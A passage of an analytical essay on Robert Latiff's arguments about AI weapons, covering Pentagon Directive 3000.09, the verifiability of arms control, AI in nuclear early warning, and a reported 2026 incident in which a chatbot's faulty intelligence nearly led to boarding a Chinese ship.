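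Bratton raised this problem in a general form, asking whether it would be enough for the United States to follow every recommendation in *Future Peace* if Russia and China followed none. Latiff answered that it is unrealistic to expect American reforms alone to make the world peaceful. But he thinks other countries often follow the United States, and that its aggressiveness and spending on new weapons frequently prompt them to arm. He gives no example of a rival that copied American restraint. He also regards Russia as willing to use any type of weapon without moral scruple, and China as somewhat more restrained, so his hope seems to rest mainly on China. Reichberg similarly thinks that Russia is highly unlikely to take part in negotiations but that China has shown some interest.

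Restraint can influence a rival only if the rival can see it. Reichberg mentions a proposal by Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic that governments publish the criteria they use to test AI weapons. Other countries would then know that they could take the time to test their own weapons without falling behind. Publishing a standard doesn't prove that an army follows it, but it lets outsiders ask whether the army does.

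### Testing, contracts and arms control

Latiff and Lucas agree most about testing. Lucas wants a testing regime that covers an AI weapon's whole life, to find and correct its weaknesses and establish who is responsible. Latiff wholeheartedly supports this and also wants strict rules for research, development and use.

Latiff emphasizes contracts because private companies do most of the Pentagon's research. "If it is not in the contract, words are meaningless," he writes, and he seems to be drawing on his career buying weapons. He complains that the Pentagon publishes principles for AI but has given its suppliers no regulations or contract language to follow. He contrasts this with European rules, which he calls specific and enforceable. If he means the European Union's AI Act, the comparison is misleading, because the act exempts military systems.

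Latiff has consistently opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. He told Harshaw in 2017 that supporters of a ban had contacted him, and that he thought they had "the right intention" but "the wrong approach." He said bans never work because the major powers would not join and development would continue in secret. He preferred an agreement among those powers to limit some weapons, check on one another and try to keep the technology from spreading, though he thought North Korea and terrorist groups would eventually get some of it anyway.

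The Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample to the claim that bans never work. It bans an entire class of weapons and sends inspectors to check, and although Syria violated it, member states have destroyed enormous declared stockpiles. Latiff seems to object mainly to a ban without inspections or the major powers, but a limited treaty without them would fail for the same reasons.

Latiff's opposition to AI weapons has softened. In 2017 he said he was "very much against lethal autonomy." In the *Existenz* reply he wrote that a ban would be neither feasible nor advisable, and that AI weapons have a role in the right battlefield circumstances under proper command and control. Reichberg also considers the campaign for a ban increasingly quixotic and would rather regulate the weapons.

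### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on these weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. Latiff told Harshaw that under this policy "a real human always has to be in the loop" and complained that no guidance on carrying it out had ever followed.

He was wrong that the directive required a human in the loop. A summary that the Federation of American Scientists published when the directive appeared quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The directive set guidelines for building such weapons, so it cannot have required a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders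 and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander might satisfy this by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then letting the weapon find individual targets.

Latiff's mistake is common. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), people routinely confuse the different categories of autonomous weapon.

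The 2023 text contains firm requirements. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get input from the operator. So Latiff exaggerated when he wrote in 2024 that the Pentagon stops short of firm requirements. His complaint about contracts is better supported, because the directive leaves officials to formulate most of the "concrete, testable requirements" for AI.

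The directive's omissions matter more for Latiff's purposes than its approvals. It does not cover cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it can exclude software that only tells an officer what to attack, which is largely the subject of Latiff's second book. Some defensive weapons are also exempt from the senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they are used only against objects such as missiles, to protect places such as a base or a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack. The supervising operator has the least time during such attacks. The exemption is understandable, since a ship without automatic defenses might sink, but it leaves some of the fastest systems without the extra scrutiny.

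The 2023 revision expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it added no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told the outlet that it was "not a major policy change." Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical and called the result inadequate. Outsiders have trouble judging how well the rules work because the Pentagon says very little about how it applies them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

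On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires a yearly review for the first time. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security commented on it, and the 2023 text applies until the Pentagon replaces it. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment.

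The memorandum may put AI requirements into contracts, as Latiff wanted, but he might not have chosen these requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes the principles as requiring that AI be reliable and controllable, which is close to Latiff's demand, and that contracts prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval. The second requirement protects the military from its suppliers but does not slow decisions in a crisis.

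Congress may add stricter rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would need a way to intervene or stop a system, and the Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses. That record would help supply the evidence that Lucas and Reichberg found missing. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the systems, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

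Meanwhile the military is moving fast. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on documents that Bloomberg obtained. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs together. A November 30 memo sets a deadline of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). One of its aims is "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. Jenkins worries about war becoming less of a burden on voters and politicians, and a force of inexpensive machines without crews could reduce that burden too.

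### Whether anyone could check an agreement

Domestic rules bind only one side, so Latiff's case for arms control depends on whether countries could verify an agreement. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), argues that they could not. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, and each side could observe the other's missile tests. AI development happens indoors, and much of it is civilian. On-site inspectors would learn little more, because they can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command, or for any military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Governments would also have to give up useful capabilities for a promise they could not check.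 He recommends that each country restrain its own use of AI instead.

Harshaw had raised the same problem with Latiff in 2017, pointing out that AI is much easier to hide than a nuclear industry. Latiff admitted that he had no "pithy answers". He suggested that countries let inspectors into their laboratories, and thought the major powers were good at estimating what a rival could really do. He mentioned as a precedent the flights that Russia and the United States made over each other's territory, under a treaty both countries have since left.

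Inspectors visiting laboratories might learn that a country is working on drone swarms, for instance, and roughly how far it has got. They would not learn whether the software in a particular drone waits for a human order, and an operator could change that with an update after they left. Lin's argument is very strong on this point.

It is weaker against agreements about conduct. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Neither navy needed to inspect the other's computers, because each could see what the other's ships did. Similar rules could keep uncrewed vessels at a distance from crewed ships, whatever software they run. They would not show how a machine will behave once shooting starts, but they could give officers more time to check whether a warning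 is false.

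## AI in nuclear command and early warning (2025–2026)

A warning of nuclear attack leaves very little time for checking, and a mistake about it could do more harm than any other. *Nuclear command and control* is the part of the command system that detects a nuclear attack, informs the leader and carries an authenticated launch order. Latiff has worked both at the depot where he waited for such orders and at the center that would have raised the alarm. In August 2025 he told WIRED how he thought AI might affect nuclear command and control.

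### From the alert to the order

A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. American satellites would detect the heat of a missile's engines within a minute or so. Warning crews would then check whether the track matched a known test or a space launch. Radars could confirm the missile only minutes later, once it rose above their horizon. If the attack still looked real, officers would call a conference with senior commanders and the president, who might have ten minutes or less to decide.

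The president would choose from plans the military had prepared and prove his identity with a code. No other official would have to agree. The Pentagon's command center would turn his choice into a short coded message, and launch crews would check that it was genuine before turning their keys.

The deadline comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which incoming warheads could destroy in their silos. American submarines at sea would survive, so a president willing to retaliate with them alone could wait until a warhead had landed. Part of the time pressure that Latiff worries about therefore comes from policy, and a government could relieve it without changing any software.

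AI could be used at almost every step. It could distinguish real launches from reflections and forest fires, combine the satellite and radar data into one judgment, estimate what the enemy intends, or draft and rank the president's options. Each of these uses would affect what the president believes when he decides, though none would give a machine the power to launch anything.

### What Petrov knew

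Latiff tells the best-known story about this problem early in *Future Peace*. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a computer reported that a satellite had detected an American missile launch, followed by four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Soviet radars never found any missiles, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

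Petrov had no proof when he made his decision, and he later put the odds at about even. But he had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and he was suspicious because the alarm had passed its automatic checks so quickly. The computer's alarm was based only on flashes of light, but Petrov also had some idea of how Americans planned wars and how Soviet engineers built satellites.

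Discussing Petrov with WIRED, Herbert Lin asked how a person is supposed to know that the machine is wrong, and whether it is fair to expect people to do this routinely. He added that Petrov had to go outside his training, and that an AI system by definition cannot go outside its training data. This second point is weaker. A current language model would probably flag five missiles as a strange first strike, because people have written about this so often, partly thanks to Petrov. It would be less likely to account for engineers having rushed one particular satellite into service, unless somebody gave it that information.

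Petrov's reasoning might also fail next time. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defense institute RUSI, describes simulations in which AI models play out international crises and any nuclear strikes are usually limited and aimed at military operations. Those strikes occur within a regional war and differ from a surprise attack on a capital, but an officer who dismissed every warning of a small attack as a malfunction could eventually dismiss a real one.

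### Two sensors, one reader

The United States confirms a nuclear attack with two different kinds of sensor, satellite and radar, rather than relying on an officer like Petrov to recognize a false alarm. This practice is called *dual phenomenology*. The satellites detect heat and the radars detect echoes. Sunlight on a cloud may cause a false satellite warning but produces no radar echo, so a single cause is unlikely to trigger false warnings from both.

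Some invented figures show how much this helps. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 checks, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong together once in a million checks. Now suppose a single AI system interprets both sensors and has a flaw that occasionally makes it report an attack from both at once. If the flaw appears with probability *c*, and each sensor otherwise errs with probability *p*, the chance of a false double alarm is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*². The table assumes 10,000 checks a year.

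| Arrangement | False double alarms per million checks | How often they happen |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors and readers | 1 | Once a century |
| One AI reads both, shared flaw once in 100,000 checks | 11 | Once in about nine years |
| One AI reads both, shared flaw once in 5,000 checks | 201 | Twice a year |

In the last row, the AI's shared flaw occurs one-fifth as often as an error by either sensor, yet false double alarms are about 200 times as frequent as with independent sensors. Better sensors would hardly reduce these false alarms, because *p*² is already tiny and almost all the risk comes from *c*.

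The figures also affect how much a president should trust a double alarm. If real attacks come once in a thousand years, the independent system will produce ten false double alarms for each real one. The system with the worse AI reader would produce about 2,000. The president would see the same two confirmations with either system.

Something like this has already happened without AI. On November 9, 1979, screens at Cheyenne Mountain, the center Latiff commanded twenty years later, showed a huge Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. The next year, a faulty computer chip produced more false missile warnings. In both cases the sensors worked properly, and the errors arose in computers between the sensors and the screens. Crews discovered the errors by checking the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. A crew that could see the sensor data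 only through an AI system would lose that check.

Jon Wolfsthal, a nonproliferation specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told WIRED that AI should not at this stage count as one of the two confirmations. Having two teams build separate systems for the two sensors might also preserve the protection, as might reading one sensor's data without AI. Separate systems would still share flaws if their builders trained them on the same simulated attacks, which is quite likely because nobody has data from a real attack.

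Requiring two confirmations also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If each sensor misses one real attack in 100, requiring both to confirm means missing about two in 100. The United States can accept this more easily than a country without submarines at sea, because it could still retaliate after a missed warning.

### What Latiff told WIRED

Latiff's remarks came out of a July 2025 meeting at the University of Chicago, where Nobel laureates listened to specialists on nuclear war and then drew up recommendations for governments. He told WIRED that AI is "like electricity" and is "going to find its way into everything." PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project* also quotes these words. In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the WIRED reporter recalls that the dozen or so people he interviewed also thought AI would inevitably be combined with nuclear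 weapons, and that this had probably begun.

The comparison of AI to electricity works well for office software and logistics, but less well for nuclear forces, which are notorious for putting off new technology. The American missile force used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Somebody has to approve, pay for and install each change to a warning system, and can decline even when AI is everywhere else.

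Latiff was also concerned that AI would reinforce confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes. This bias affected Soviet intelligence in the early 1980s, when the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in ministries. Officers who did not believe an attack was coming reported such signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports then seemed to justify Moscow's fear. Software that searches millions of messages for signs of an attack could supply far more of them. It might also help correct the bias if someone asked it to search equally hard for signs of peace, but frightened people may not think to ask for that.

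He also doubted how meaningful human control would be, even if a human kept it. A president would face the same difficulty as the naval officer in the invented example, who had ten seconds and no second radar, except that the president would be deciding about cities. Wolfsthal had a related worry that automating parts of nuclear command would create openings for an enemy or produce recommendations that people could not understand.

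Latiff also said that as a former commander he knew what it was to answer for his decisions, and that when someone is killed, people need to know whom to blame. There may be no court left after a nuclear war to hold anyone responsible, but accountability also affects how people act beforehand. An officer who will have to answer for passing on a false warning has a reason to check it, and may check less carefully if everyone would blame the software.

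Latiff made these remarks in a few sentences of an interview. He did not name any system that a country had installed or estimate the danger, so the remarks develop the concerns of *Future Peace* but add little evidence for them.

### The case for AI in the system

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said in a 2024 speech that his forces needed AI. He wanted "human-led" tools that would help leaders make complicated decisions quickly. This does not really answer Latiff, who also expects humans to lead but asks how much their leadership would be worth. The tools might still be better than what they replace. The computer that alarmed Petrov mistook sunlight for rocket engines, and a modern system trained on thousands of recorded launches and reflections would be much less likely to do so. Software might also have detected that the "attack"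 of 1979 was identical to a training exercise.

These improvements are in recognizing launches, and there are plenty of examples to learn from. Judging whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war is a different task, for which there are no examples.

Robert Peters, a specialist in nuclear deterrence, argued in August 2026 that AI could help leaders understand escalation. The simulations that RUSI published are an example. In them, a country tends to use nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose a regional war by conventional means, well before the state is in danger of collapse. The escalation that follows often stays limited. If this is right, leaders should be most careful with an opponent whose army is losing, even if nobody threatens its capital. They could learn this in peacetime, when they have weeks to discuss the results.

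The article's author had reached similar conclusions through tabletop exercises and political analysis, and regards the agreement as support. That support may be weaker than it looks, because language models learn from human writing, including strategists' work on nuclear war, and their output may partly repeat those strategists' opinions. This would be an example of the confirmation bias that Latiff described.

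Another simulation was less reassuring. In a King's College London preprint, chatbots almost always chose to threaten nuclear use in a war game, according to Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026). The two results can both be true, because a player may threaten often but strike rarely and only on a small scale. Even so, a president would need to know which tendency a tool had before asking it to predict an opponent's next move.

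Peter Singer, who writes on technology and war, thinks the fear of an AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more likely dangers. His objection applies more to films and headlines than to Latiff. Latiff and Wolfsthal both worry about one of those dangers, that people will act on bad information from a machine.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an AI error of this kind reached forces that were preparing to act. An intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

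*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of CNN's story. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis.

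Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and halted the operation. CNN did not identify these officials and could not determine what the ship was carrying.

The machine's error was ordinary. The more serious failure came afterward, when the claim circulated within the military before anyone had checked it against the evidence. The mixture of public and secret sources may have made matters worse, because a reader could easily think two kinds of evidence confirmed each other when one program had interpreted both, much as in the example of the two sensors.

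The press coverage has the same weakness, because The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and other reports repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it. That account is detailed and plausible, but it depends on four anonymous people. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had no immediate comment.

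One of them said the report "almost started a war." *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. The evidence supports a dangerous confrontation at sea, but what China would have done is a guess, and an earlier case suggests it might have stopped well short of war. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks until the governments agreed on an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but nobody fired a shot.

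The *Yinhe* incident also shows that American intelligence could make this mistake without AI. AI lets one analyst produce a polished report much faster, but checking it takes as long as before. A forced boarding during a war would also have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

The episode supports Latiff's views on decision support more than his views on speed. People were in charge throughout, and they nearly acted on a false claim because a machine had supplied it. The operation was stopped because they had enough time to examine the evidence. Officers facing a possible missile attack would have only minutes to do that.

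The Pentagon is not well prepared to catch the next such error. CNN found that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Schuler notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January for an "AI-first" force, with AI support for decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution."

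### The Doomsday Clock and the call for a treaty

Latiff was still a member of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Science and Security Board in January 2026. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded the magazine in 1945. Each year the board, a panel of experts, sets the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. On January 27 it moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, according to the Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026).

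The clock's setting is a judgment, not a measurement, so the four seconds do not correspond to any change in the probability of war. AI was only one of several reasons. The board also wrote at length about the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the fighting between India and Pakistan, the end of nuclear arms control, climate change and biological threats.

The Science and Security Board's passage on military AI, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), comes close to Latiff's position. The board considers logistics and planning relatively harmless, as Latiff did in his reply to Reichberg, and is most concerned about nuclear command and control. It notes that the head of Strategic Command promised that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear weapons, but thought AI could conceivably become part of the systems that support that decision.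 The board warns that even with a human in the loop, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger". Users cannot inspect the reasoning of such systems. The statement is from the whole board, and it is impossible to tell which words, if any, are Latiff's. Herbert Lin joined the board in June, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026).

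The board asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command. In July 2025, the Chicago laureates' declaration had urged nuclear-armed states to ensure meaningful human control over nuclear command, and in 2026 laureates called for a treaty. Any treaty governing software would face the verification problem that Lin described. Outsiders already disagree about how much AI China's forces use. The board thinks all three powers are incorporating AI across their defense sectors, while two specialists told Euronews that no public information suggests China has integrated it into its military.

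In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That covers the president's order but none of the software that would inform it. The United States and China could build on this with a second understanding about the warning itself, for example by keeping one kind of sensor free of AI. Neither country could check that the other had complied, but each would have a good reason to comply even if it suspected the other of cheating, because doing so would protect it from its own false alarms.
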